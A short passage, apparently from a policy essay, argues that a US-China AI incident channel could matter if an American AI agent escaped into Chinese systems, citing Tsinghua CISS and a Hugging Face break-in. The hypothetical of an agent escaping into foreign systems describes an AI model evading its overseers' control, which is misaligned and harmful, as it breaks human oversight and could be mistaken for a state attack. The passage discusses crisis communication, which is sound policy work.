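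The incident channel may provide an earlier test. Tsinghua CISS cites the Hugging Face break-in as a reason the two countries need to keep talking. If an American agent escaped into Chinese systems, a prompt warning could stop Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack. The warning would also reveal some of what the newest American models can do, and the company involved would probably ask Washington to say as little as possible.
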